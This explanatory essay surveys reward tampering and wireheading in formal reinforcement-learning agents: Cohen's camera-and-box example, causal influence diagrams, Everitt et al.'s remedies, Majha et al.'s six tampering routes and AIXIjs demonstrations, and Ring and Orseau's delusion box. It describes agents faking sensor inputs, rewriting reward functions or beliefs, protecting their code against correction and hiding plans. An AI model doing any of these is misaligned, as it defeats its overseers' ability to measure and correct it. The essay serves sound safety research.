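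Of the three definitions, only the ideal function allows a reward to arrive in error. If the reward is simply the number in a cell, or the number the program reads, that number cannot be a mistake about what the reward was. Philosophers who study how mental states come to be about things have long regarded the possibility of error as essential to this.

### The problem of distal content

A theory of mental content has to explain why a mental state is about one thing and not another. When somebody sees a chair across the room, the chair, the light it reflects, and the pattern of activity in their retinas all help cause a state in their brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that this state must represent the chair, since otherwise the person would not try to walk over and sit on it. The problem of distal content is to explain why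 the state represents the chair and none of the nearer causes.

A theory on which a state represents whatever causes it cannot do this. It also implies that a state can never misrepresent anything. If crumpled paper blowing down the street makes somebody think they see a cat, the paper is one of the causes of that state, so the state correctly represents the paper, according to the theory.

The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if

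$$P(C\mid R)=1$$

as long as certain background conditions hold. In one of Dretske's examples, a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door, until people start making doorbells out of nuts and the squirrels ring them too. The same is true of the box. A reward of 0.8 indicated that the box showed 0.8 for as long as nothing could come between the box and the camera. A theory of perception can treat such conditions as background, but the agent with the paper can change them whenever it likes.

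A function leaves room for error because things sometimes fail to perform their functions. But Dretske saw in 1986 that a function does not settle how far out in the world the content lies. His example was an ocean bacterium that cannot tolerate oxygen. It contains tiny magnets that pull it towards magnetic north, which in its usual habitat takes it down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A person with a bar magnet can lead it up towards the surface, where it dies. If the magnets' function is to indicate sediment without oxygen, they misrepresented where it was. But they worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The bacterium's past gives no reason to prefer one description, because its ancestors found the sediment by following the field.

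An agent whose camera is behind a sheet of paper is in much the same position as a bacterium near a bar magnet. We can describe the camera's output as a false report about the box or a true report about the image in front of it.

### Which solutions carry over

Dretske's solution relies on animals that can detect the same thing in several ways. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either is enough to produce the same internal state, so it would be arbitrary to say that the state is about just the image or just the rattle. The only candidate that isn't arbitrary is the snake. One could object that the state represents "this image or that sound", but Dretske replied that the rat can learn new signs, such as a smell, so no fixed list of stimuli captures what the state is about.

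The philosopher Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list is then complete. Garson answers that the list of a particular rat at a particular time was never the content, because no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to that list. The rats have a mechanism for responding to whatever signs each of them happens to learn.

A designer could apply the same approach to reward by pointing three cameras at the box and using the median of their readings. If the box shows 0.8 and the agent covers one camera with a 0.3, the reward is still 0.8. This refutes the model in which reward is what that camera sees, and the distal model survives. But if the agent covers two cameras, the reward falls to 0.3 and the distal model fails as before. Adding cameras only increases the reward the agent must give up to run the test. With 101 cameras the agent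 has to cover 51, and if it loses a full step's reward for each one, the threshold in the earlier example rises from $5/N$ to $255/N$, where $N$ is the number of steps left. An agent with a million steps left would still run the test if it gave the proximal model a starting probability above about 1 in 3,900.

Moreover, no number of cameras would be enough, because their readings all meet in a single number in the computer's memory, and that number is a candidate for what the agent is maximising. The rat's different routes also meet, in its internal state, but nobody supposes that the state is about itself. Dretske's solution can rule out the links before the routes meet, but not the meeting point or anything after it.

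Peter Schulte's solution adds a preference for simple causes. If a state could represent either one distant object or a long list of nearby stimuli, Schulte chooses the object because it is less disjunctive. Garson objects that this is ad hoc, since nothing else in the theory explains why content should avoid lists. This objection matters less to an engineer, who can give an agent whatever prior works. A prior that penalises lists would favour "the number on the box" over "the middle reading of these 101 cameras", but it would not penalise "the number in this memory cell", which is not a list.

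Karen Neander appealed to the difference between means and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that evolution selected the visual system for responding to light because this was a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so the visual state represents the object. The same reasoning applies easily to the signal in the reward channel. The designers pointed the camera at the box so that the computer would register the box's number, and did not build the box to give the camera something to record. The signal therefore has the function of reporting the box's number, and it is false when the agent covers the camera.

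The agent could accept all of this and cover the camera anyway. People know that a taste for sweetness evolved because sugar contains energy, and they still put artificial sweetener in their coffee. Neander's theory assigns the signal a meaning, but the agent's rule for choosing actions doesn't depend on that meaning.

The comparison with evolution also fails because selection acts on different things in the two cases. A bacterium that follows its magnets into oxygen dies, whatever the magnets register, so natural selection acts on the distal outcome. In the box example, the algorithm favours behaviour according to the number that reaches it, and the box affects this only through that number. The agent's habits were therefore selected for getting a higher number into memory, and working to raise the number on the box was a means to that end. This reverses the bacterium's case, in which following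 the magnets is a means of avoiding oxygen.

Better statistics about the chain would not solve the problem either. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and distality*, examined theories that define content entirely by the probabilities relating a state to its possible causes. Of the 8 basic theories and 240 hybrids they considered, some could exclude lists of unrelated causes and some could exclude causes at the wrong distance, but none could do both. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, likewise find that recent theories based on information alone put content at the wrong distance. These results concern what a state means, so they do not show that an agent will choose badly. They do suggest that an agent trying to work out what its reward was supposed to measure would need something besides its record, such as knowledge of why the designers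 built the channel.

It can also be hard to say where the far end of the chain is. Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they have eaten potassium, and toads that evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. The toad's visual state might represent something red or something rich in potassium. The number on the box likewise represents the state of the world, and the only reason the difference between them doesn't matter is that the box is infallible. It would matter if a person typed in how satisfied they were. In Cohen's distal model of that case, reward comes from the person's satisfaction, but the designers may have cared about the conditions that normally satisfy people. Garson treats the toad's case as a separate problem, because being red and being rich in potassium are properties of the same insect, and the question is only which one the toad represents.

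### Bridge hypotheses

An agent whose world model includes its own hardware needs to know which events in that model are its percepts. Rob Bensinger used the term "bridge hypothesis" for a claim about which events those are. In a 2015 paper on realistic world models, Nate Soares described the wider task as inferring, from sensory data, a universe that contains the agent and carries out its computations.

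AIXI has no separate place for bridge hypotheses, but its programs contain them. A program that predicts reward by simulating the room with the box in it must also pick out one number from the simulation and print it. Its length is therefore roughly the sum of two parts:

$$\ell(q)\approx\ell(\text{world})+\ell(\text{bridge})$$

If the simulated world contains $2^{40}$ memory cells, or about a trillion, it takes up to 40 bits to single one out. Specifying either of two neighbouring cells usually takes about the same number of bits, so the prior does little to distinguish them. Experience can help much more. Suppose that every cell holds a new random bit at each step, independent of the others. About half of the remaining wrong cells then fail to match the agent's percept at each step. After 40 steps about one wrong cell is left, and after 50 steps the chance that any wrong cell has matched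 every percept is about one in a thousand.

This supports a common reply to critics of AIXI, which is that a computable agent, unlike AIXI, could include its own program among its hypotheses and learn where it is in the world the same way it learns anything else. The reply seems right about finding a camera or a memory cell. A robot that raises its arm and sees an arm go up on the screen has learned a lot about which body is its own.

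It is less convincing about what happens when the hardware changes. Suppose engineers offer to copy the agent to a new computer, where it will receive a reward of 1 at every step, and to switch off the old one. On one hypothesis, the agent's reward is the number in a cell of the old computer, so accepting ends its rewards. On the other, its reward is whatever its program reads, so accepting brings a 1 at every step. If the agent accepted as an experiment, the copy would record a reward of 1, but this would not favour either hypothesis, because they differ only over whether the copy's reward is the agent's own. Both correctly describe what the new computer will do, so both give that record a probability of 1, and by Bayes' rule their relative weights stay the same.

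A computable agent would still accept or refuse the offer, because its program has to treat future rewards in some definite way. Its choice would come from how the programmer wrote the action rule. More experience would help the agent predict the two computers, but not decide which of their numbers to count as reward.

An agent with a poor bridge hypothesis could also cover the camera without adopting the proximal model. Suppose its goal is a high number on the box, and its world model leaves out the camera. It holds a sheet of paper marked 1 in front of the camera, receives a 1, and concludes that raising the paper changed the number on the box. It would then keep the paper in place and believe that it was making the world better. A second camera with a clear view of the box could correct the mistake, but only if the agent's world model allowed for a camera being wrong.

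### Goldberg's objection

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, objects to the standard formalism for a different reason, which is that it makes reward part of the environment. The 2025 blog post *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?* sets out the case and credits Goldberg and Hadi Vafaii with stating it well. An animal's brain receives electrical signals from nerve cells and has to infer everything else. For example, light reaches the eye, but the brain works out colour. The post argues that reward is similar, because the world does not send out a score and an animal has to judge from changes in its situation whether things have gone well. It concludes that the mechanism that produces reward should belong to the agent, and notes that this contradicts Sutton and Barto's convention.

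Part of the disagreement is over where to draw the boundary between agent and environment, which Sutton and Barto accept can go in several places. Singh et al. (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, had already divided the environment in a diagram into an external part and an internal part, with all reward coming from the internal part. The agent in this diagram is only the part of the animal that learns and decides, so the animal produces its own reward, as Goldberg wants, but the reward still comes from outside the agent. The post's claim that intrinsic reward breaks a basic assumption of reinforcement learning therefore seems too strong.

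Goldberg's objection has more force when it concerns what the reward is calculated from. Let $o_t$ be the camera's image at step $t$, and let $\hat s_t$ be the agent's best estimate of the number on the box, given everything that it has seen and done. An agent could calculate its reward in either of two ways:

$$r_t=R(o_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r_t=R(\hat s_t)$$

Both calculations happen inside the agent. If the reward depends on the image, a sheet of paper marked 1 still produces a reward of 1, so moving the calculation inside the agent makes no difference. If the reward depends on the estimate, the paper doesn't increase it, because the agent remembers putting up the paper and its estimate stays near 0.8. The agent would then have a reason to keep the camera's view clear, since a covered camera makes it harder to tell whether its work is succeeding.

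An agent of this second kind could still raise its reward by interfering with the process that produces $\hat s_t$, if it can reach that process and its action rule counts the resulting inflated estimates. The designers also have to write $R$ before they know what the agent's world model will look like. An agent that learns its own model may have no variable called "the number on the box", so the designers would have to find whatever part of the model plays that role. They would need their own bridge hypothesis connecting the box to something inside the agent.

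Cohen doubts that designers can avoid the problem by specifying the goal directly. He told Hear This Idea that he had seen no convincing proposal to turn a sentence such as "make the world better" into a program that selects actions as the sentence's author intended, though he did not call it impossible. He also argues that a general agent must learn some of its goals as it acts, as in his example of the unfamiliar video games. Such an agent must use some of its observations to find out what the task is, and it may be able to tamper with those observations.

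## Causal diagrams that put the reward machinery inside the world

A causal influence diagram represents a decision, with arrows from the agent's action to whatever the action can affect. The camera, the wire and the reward program can each appear separately in the diagram, making it easier to see which ones the agent could use to get more reward. Researchers have used these diagrams to explain why an agent might take over its reward channel and to design agents that would gain nothing by doing so.

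### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give an example with three squares in a row. A mouse in the middle square decides to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. A piece of cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. The diagram is

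$$\text{decision}\to\text{position}\to\text{utility}$$

By convention, decisions are squares, utilities are diamonds and everything else is a circle. A solid arrow means one thing can directly affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left, so it should choose right.

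Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define what it means for an agent to have a reason to control something. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \text{what the agent knows}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \text{what the agent knows}]$$

Here $U$ is the utility, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under some decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision the agent actually made. If the mouse chooses right but ends up where it would have been after choosing left, its expected utility falls from 0.70 to 0.30. The mouse therefore has a control incentive on its position.

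The paper proves that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when some path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to the utility. "Allows" means only that some set of probabilities would create the incentive. If the cheese were equally likely to be on either side, the arrows would be the same, but the mouse would gain nothing by controlling its own position. If there is no such path, there is no incentive whatever the probabilities are, so a diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present.

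*MONA* (2025) uses the theorem to compare an ordinary reinforcement learner with a MONA agent. The ordinary learner can have a control incentive on every later state and reward. The MONA agent's objective includes only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval of its current action, so no path runs from that action through later states to the objective. The agent can still have an incentive to influence the approval, because the approval lies on a path from its action to its objective.

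A control incentive also differs from an intention. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether controlling a variable would matter to an optimal policy.

### Two diagrams of the box

The distal and proximal models are rival claims about which node has an arrow directly into the reward. On the distal model, the arrow comes from the box:

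$$\text{action}\to\text{box}\to\text{reward}$$

The box also affects the camera's image, and so does the action, since the agent can hold up a sheet of paper. But no arrow leads from the image to the reward, so the agent has no control incentive on the image. On the proximal model, there are two paths:

$$\text{action}\to\text{box}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{action}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}$$

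The first path represents honest work, and the second represents using the sheet of paper. The diagram allows an incentive on both the box and the image, but it does not show which path would bring more reward, because that depends on numbers it leaves out, such as how hard it is to improve the world.

Representing an agent that is unsure which model is right requires a third diagram, with arrows into the reward from both the box and the image, and a hidden node that determines which of the two affects the reward. A dotted arrow also runs from each reward to the next action, because the agent learns from the reward. In the test with the paper, the reward gives the agent information about the hidden node, so the agent has a reason to influence the image even if it expects the distal model to be right.

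In Cohen's argument, the agent has to discover the causal relationships. Most work with these diagrams leaves this step out. Everitt, Carey and colleagues list the need to know the causal relationships as a limit of their method, but they mean that the person drawing the diagram must know them.

### Tampering with the reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reward machinery into the implemented reward function, which is the program that calculates the reward, and the inputs to that program. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable agent could tamper with the reward function by using this bug to change how the game scores. A self-driving car would be tampering with the inputs if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver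 to appear to be at its destination. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes reward tampering as direct modification of the reward function, which excludes the sheet of paper because it changes only an input.

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world and $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function at step $t$, so that the reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. The designers want the agent to earn reward along the path $A_1\to S_2\to R_2$, where $A_1$ is its first action. If the agent can change these settings, there is also a path $A_1\to\Theta_2\to R_2$.

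Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent visits a user on one square, the user corrects the settings. Two other squares let the agent switch the rewards for each rock and each diamond between −1 and +1. The best plan for a standard reinforcement learner is to set both to +1 and push everything into the goal area. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an agent that expects to tamper with its reward one day has a reason to preserve itself and hide its plans long before then.

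One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. At step $k$, a standard agent maximises the first of these sums, and a *current-reward-function* agent maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent still predicts the future, but it scores its predictions with the program it has now. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, describe this as evaluating simulations instead of simulating evaluations. The agent no longer has an incentive to raise rewards by rewriting the program, because $\Theta_k$ is already fixed when it acts at step $k$. Its action can change $\Theta_{k+1}$, but $\Theta_{k+1}$ does not appear in the second sum.

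A change to the program would still affect what the agent does later. One version of the agent takes this into account when it plans, so it has a reason to protect its current program. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The other version plans as if it would always follow its current program. It has no reason to change or protect the program, so it does not avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. The first version is harder for a hacker to subvert, but also harder for its owners to correct.

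These results depend on assumptions that the diagrams express as missing arrows. The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own future settings. For the version of the agent that protects its program, the program's settings must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change them just to learn from the user's reaction.

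Cohen used similar reasoning when the host of Hear This Idea asked him why an agent able to defend itself against comets would not just alter its own code. He answered that the agent judges actions by the number the camera sees, and changing the code does not raise that number. The host then suggested a still more proximal model, under which changing the code might raise the reward. An agent that judged plans by its current reward function would have no incentive to rewrite the program or its output. It would still have an incentive to put a picture of a 1 in front of the camera, because the current program would give that a high score.

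### Treating the reward as evidence

In another design, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function instead of the implemented one. It cannot observe the intended function, and it treats whatever the user tells it as evidence about what that function is. Under this interpretation, covering the camera makes one reading wrong but leaves the goal unchanged.

In the diagram, the user's data affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. If the data are private and carry no other information about the world, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make them more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows it can trust the user goes to the user as soon as possible. Wanting information can still be harmful, and the paper mentions an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

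The main difficulty is that the agent needs to know how the data depend on the intended reward function. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relationship from experience, and the designers have to specify it. If they specify it wrongly, the agent may treat corrupted data as sound or ignore a genuine correction.

A variant called the counterfactual reward function avoids having to specify this dependence. The agent maximises the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, so its actual behaviour can't change its objective. But the agent may ignore a real correction that its user would not have made under the harmless policy.

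### Tampering with the inputs

To model the sheet of paper, Everitt and colleagues add a node $\Theta^O_t$ for the relationship between the world and what the sensors report. If the agent can alter this relationship, the diagram contains the path $A_1\to\Theta^O_2\to O_2\to R_2$, where $O_2$ is the observation the reward program receives. In their second grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and special squares let it add fake diamonds to its view. It can earn the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

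In this grid, the agent and the reward program share a camera, so tampering with the program's view also blinds the agent. That reduces the incentive to tamper, since the agent may need to see to plan. Separate cameras would make tampering more attractive, because the agent could cover the program's camera and still see clearly through its own.

The reward program could use the agent's whole history instead of only its latest view. In this grid, a program that rewarded only stepping up, stepping right and then stopping would make the agent gather the diamond. Such a program exists whenever a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, but a designer who knew the sequence could program it into the agent directly.

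In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy, which calculates the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, like the reward based on an estimate of the number on the box. The diagram alone does not show that this removes the incentive to tamper, because in Everitt and colleagues' full model a path still runs from tampering through observations and beliefs to the reward. Where the incentive does disappear, the reason is how the agent updates its beliefs.

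Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a diamond is in the goal area, and its reward equals that probability. If it looks, its probability will become 1 or 0, with an equal chance of each. If it covers the lens, its probability stays at 0.5. The expected reward is 0.5 either way. In general, Bayes' rule guarantees that an agent's present probability is the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, so the agent cannot expect to raise this reward just by changing what it sees.

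The guarantee fails if the reward is not proportional to the probability. Suppose the program gives a reward of 1 when the agent's probability is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Covering the lens then yields 1 for certain, while looking yields 0.5 on average, so the agent has a reason not to look. With a threshold of 0.99, the agent has a reason to look, because covering the lens yields 0 and looking still yields 0.5 on average. This agrees with Everitt and colleagues' suggestion that a program could give reward only when the task is clearly complete.

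The agent's beliefs are also stored in a machine. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9), so an agent could reverse its reward by swapping one model for the other. Everitt and colleagues apply the earlier remedy by having the agent evaluate the future with the beliefs its current predictive model would form. An agent that also plans as if it would keep this model has no incentive to change it, provided the model is private and the reward program stays fixed. The program must still interpret the beliefs correctly, or the agent could seek out beliefs that the program misinterprets.

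### Six ways for AIXI to wirehead

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, start from AIXI and move its parts into the world one group at a time. They begin with three structural equations, which state what each node depends on:

$$s_t=f_s(s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad (o_t,r_t)=f_e(s_t),\qquad a_t=f_a(\pi_t,\text{history})$$

The action is supposed to change the state $s_t$, which produces an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The first unintended arrow runs directly from the action to the reward signal. The agent might also alter the observation, but at this stage it has no incentive to falsify the observation because the reward does not depend on it.

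Next, a human designer writes a reward function $R_0$ and an observation function $O_0$, which the agent can later change:

$$R_t=f_R(R_{t-1},s_t,a_t),\qquad O_t=f_O(O_{t-1},s_t,a_t)$$

The agent can now alter $R_t$ so that every state earns the maximum reward. It still gains nothing from corrupting $O_t$. That changes at the third stage, which replaces a reward based on the true state with one based on the observation:

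$$r_t=R_t(o_t)$$

Majha and colleagues regard this as the realistic case, since a reward program always depends on some observation of the world. The last stage follows Hibbard and bases the reward on a belief $b_t$, which an update function $B_t$ produces from the history:

$$B_t=f_B(B_{t-1},s_t,a_t),\qquad b_t=B_t(s_t\mid\text{history}),\qquad r_t=R_t(b_t)$$

This gives six unintended arrows.

| Arrow from the action to... | How the agent could use it | When it first has an incentive |
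|---|---|---|
| 1. the reward signal $r_t$ | Overwrite the signal with the highest number | From the start |
| 2. the reward function $R_t$ | Make every state earn the maximum | When the function is part of the world |
| 3. the observation $o_t$ | Replace it with the highest-scoring observation | When reward depends on observations |
| 4. the observation function $O_t$ | Make every state look like the highest-scoring one | When reward depends on observations |
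| 5. the belief $b_t$ | Write the highest-scoring belief into memory | When reward depends on beliefs |
| 6. the belief update $B_t$ | Make it always produce that belief | When reward depends on beliefs |

Majha and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that gets more reward when it believes a room is tidier. The robot could increase its reward by editing that belief in its memory, but not by closing its eyes. The researchers leave open whether an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule could have an incentive to edit them.

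The two papers reach different conclusions about beliefs because their agents maximise different things. In Majha and colleagues' equations, the reward depends on whatever belief is in memory, including one the agent has just written there. Everitt and colleagues' agent scores the future using the beliefs its current model would form from what actually happens, so rewriting a belief does not change the score. The difference is clearest for the first arrow, because an agent that maximises the signal $r_t$ can overwrite it, and basing the signal on beliefs offers no protection.

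### What counts as wireheading

Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if no arrow leads from its action to any node except the state. An agent with at least one other such arrow is *partially embedded*. Let $q$ be a program that specifies an environment, $\Pi_D(q)$ the set of policies for the dualistic agent in it, and $\Pi_P(q)$ the set for the partially embedded one. A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if

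$$\Pi_D(q)\neq\Pi_P(q)$$

for every non-simple environment, meaning one in which neither set contains all the possible policies. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. Roughly, a vulnerable agent may wirehead and a strongly vulnerable one always does. The authors say that they do not know how to tell the two apart reliably.

The definition also covers some helpful behaviour. For example, a robot that improved its own observation function would be acting on a node other than the state. Majha and colleagues accept that their definition may wrongly include cases where an agent corrects a human mistake.

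A deeper problem is that the definition depends on how someone draws the diagram. If the camera's view has its own node, an agent that holds up a sheet of paper in front of the camera acts on something other than the state, so it is partially embedded. If the state includes everything in the room, the same agent affects the camera only through the state, so it is dualistic. In Hutter's robot, AIXI could pull out its receiver without an extra arrow in the diagram, because the receiver was already part of the environment. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about their own grid, where only the designers' interpretation identifies two of the squares as a reward function, and an ordinary model of the grid contains no such thing as tampering.

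### The blue tile

Majha and colleagues tested the first four arrows in AIXIjs, a program that runs small approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moves around a square grid with 7 to 20 squares on each side. It gets a small penalty for moving and a larger one for bumping into walls, and it has to find a dispenser that sometimes gives a reward.

One blue tile gives the agent a chance to wirehead. In the original demonstration, by another researcher, stepping on the tile replaces every later reward with the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely, about 10¹⁶. The paper adds versions in which the tile changes the reward function, the observations or the observation function, and reports that the agent chose to wirehead in each. Agents with too little computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead consistently took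 it.

These simulations are demonstrations more than measurements, since the paper gives no success rates for different grid sizes or planning horizons. The opportunity to tamper was built into the grid, on a tile the agent could walk to, and in the original version the reward was so large that even a slim chance of reaching it would have justified the trip. The agent also already knew the layout of the grid, except for the location of the dispenser. The simulations show that a planner will tamper when tampering yields more reward. They do not test whether an agent would come to prefer the proximal model, because the agent never had to work out where its reward came from, and they do not include tampering with beliefs.

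### What the diagrams keep outside the world

None of the six arrows leads to the policy $\pi_t$ or to the process that chooses the action. The equation for $a_t$ takes the history, not the belief $b_t$, as input, so a cleaning robot could make its reward function register a spotless room and still plan with an accurate record of the dirt. In a real machine, the planner might well use the same beliefs, and editing them would then make the robot worse at everything else, including protecting its computer.

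Diagrams can relax this assumption. Everitt and Hutter give the policy its own node at each step, which the world can alter:

$$\pi_{t+1}=f_\pi(\pi_t,s_t,a_t)$$

An agent can then either predict what would happen if something later changed the policy it adopts now, or assume that the policy will last. The anvil's damage to AIXI's decision rule is one such change.

Their policy still maps a record of percepts to an action from a fixed set. They list objective action and observation channels, and an objective sequence of time steps, among the limitations of their method. Majha and colleagues also say that they assume objective channels and do not address errors that might arise if the agent defined those channels differently. So the interface stays fixed even when the agent can alter its reward, beliefs and policy.

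Everitt and Hutter consider an agent that builds itself a new set of sensors and motors, uses them to act in the world, and feeds pleasant images to its original camera. The agents in their theory do not specifically look for such plans, because by definition they choose among policies for the original channels. Everitt and Hutter say it is an open question whether a practical system would stay within this definition.

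Some researchers have tried to find the agent by experiment instead of assuming where it is. Kenton and colleagues define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that learns of the change starts to choose left. A thermostat does not adapt when somebody makes its heater cool the room, so it is not an agent by itself, though it may count as one together with the people who designed it. For similar reasons, the process that trains a reinforcement learner counts as an agent, but the policy generally does not once training has stopped.

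Which variable counts as a decision depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues ask whether a neural network's decision is its internal activity or its outward behaviour. If people reward different behaviour, training changes the internal activity but not the rule that turns it into behaviour. They conclude that, given these variables, only the internal activity can be the decision.

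The same kind of experiment could help show whether training favours a high number in the memory cell or in the register. Suppose engineers rewire the computer so that the register holds 1 minus the number in the cell, and then train the agent again. If its new behaviour lowers the number in the cell, training must favour a high number in the register or somewhere after it. The engineers can design such an experiment only after they have listed the candidates it should distinguish.

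Tampering is also hard to show in a causal diagram because it can change the causal relationships themselves, as when an agent splices a wire. Everitt, Carey and colleagues note that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in these diagrams. The usual solution is to add a node for each relationship the agent might alter, as with the nodes for the reward function and the camera's view. For an agent made of ordinary hardware, the diagram would also need nodes for the connections that carry out its planning and those that deliver its percepts.

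Whoever draws the diagram can choose between the distal and proximal models by deciding which node is the diamond, such as the received signal or the agent's current estimate of the number on the box. The paths in the diagram don't determine that decision.

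## What formal agents do when they can alter their inputs, memory or code

Theorists can start from AIXI, weaken the boundary between agent and world one assumption at a time, and work out what the agent then does. Ring and Orseau did this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), first giving the agent control over its inputs and then letting the world rewrite the agent's code.

### The delusion box

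Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world as it really is, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. At each step $t$, the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program $d_t$ for the box. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation $o^e_t$, and the box runs the program on it, so the agent receives

$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

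At first the program passes everything through unchanged. The sheet of paper in front of the camera is a crude delusion box, but Ring and Orseau's agent can make its box display anything. They assume that the agent has explored enough to be sufficiently sure that the box exists. Their agent therefore starts with good evidence that it can control what it receives, which Cohen's agent gets only later.

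They consider four agents, which differ in what gives them utility.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward contained in its observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Observations that show it has reached a goal, the sooner the better | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a sequence that is easy to predict |
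| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out as many possible environments as they can | Avoids relying on it |

For the reinforcement learner, let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward without it. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step. Not using it earns at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if honest work would earn a perfect 1 in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

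$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.8, the threshold is about 0.83. This calculation favours honest work because it assumes that a failed attempt at faking earns nothing. In the earlier camera example, a failed attempt still earned 0.5 and the agent switched at 0.6.

The goal-seeker can switch much sooner, because it values a goal half as much for each step of delay. If a convincing fake takes three steps and reaching the goal takes ten, the agent uses the box when the probability that the box exists is above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeker uses the box because it makes fewer mistakes learning that the box exists than learning the complicated world behind it. The knowledge-seeker has little to learn from a display it programmed itself, so it looks at the inner environment instead.

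Only the reinforcement learner can fake its utility and still observe its environment, because it can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. The goal-seeker and prediction-seeker have to replace what they observe, so the reinforcement learner is better placed to notice somebody coming to switch it off.

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and argue for them without claiming full proofs. The result for the reinforcement learner needs little proof, because its utility is a number that the delusion box can set. Cohen and colleagues (2019) cite this result as the reason AIXI cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. The original boundary still holds in this setting, because the agent has a fixed interface and nothing can alter its memory or code.

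### When the world can rewrite the code

In the second half of the paper, the agent's code sits in the inner environment, which can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever code it finds there. At each step the agent also proposes the next version of its code, and the environment returns the version that will actually run. The value of an action $a$ after history $h$ becomes

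$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid h,a)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v(h',\,c(h'))\big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of what the environment returns, $h'$ is the history one step later, $u$ is the utility, and $w$ is the weight of that step. The new code is $c$, and $c(h')$ is the action it would choose. AIXI's equation has a maximum at every later step, on the assumption that the same agent will still be choosing. This equation replaces that maximum with $c(h')$, so an anvil that changes the code also changes the agent's predictions about its own behaviour.

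Ring and Orseau compare a reinforcement learner in this situation with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its code is the same as at the start. They consider a special case in which the only possible replacement for the agent's code is a "simpleton" program that makes the delusion box output 0 forever. The reinforcement learner then earns 1 per step as long as its code is intact and 0 afterwards. The two agents have the same utility at every step, so they behave identically if they both know their environment.

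The result depends on the simpleton being bad at faking rewards. If the replacement also set the box to 1, the survival agent would still resist it, but the reinforcement learner would have no reason to, because it protects its code only to keep its reward high.

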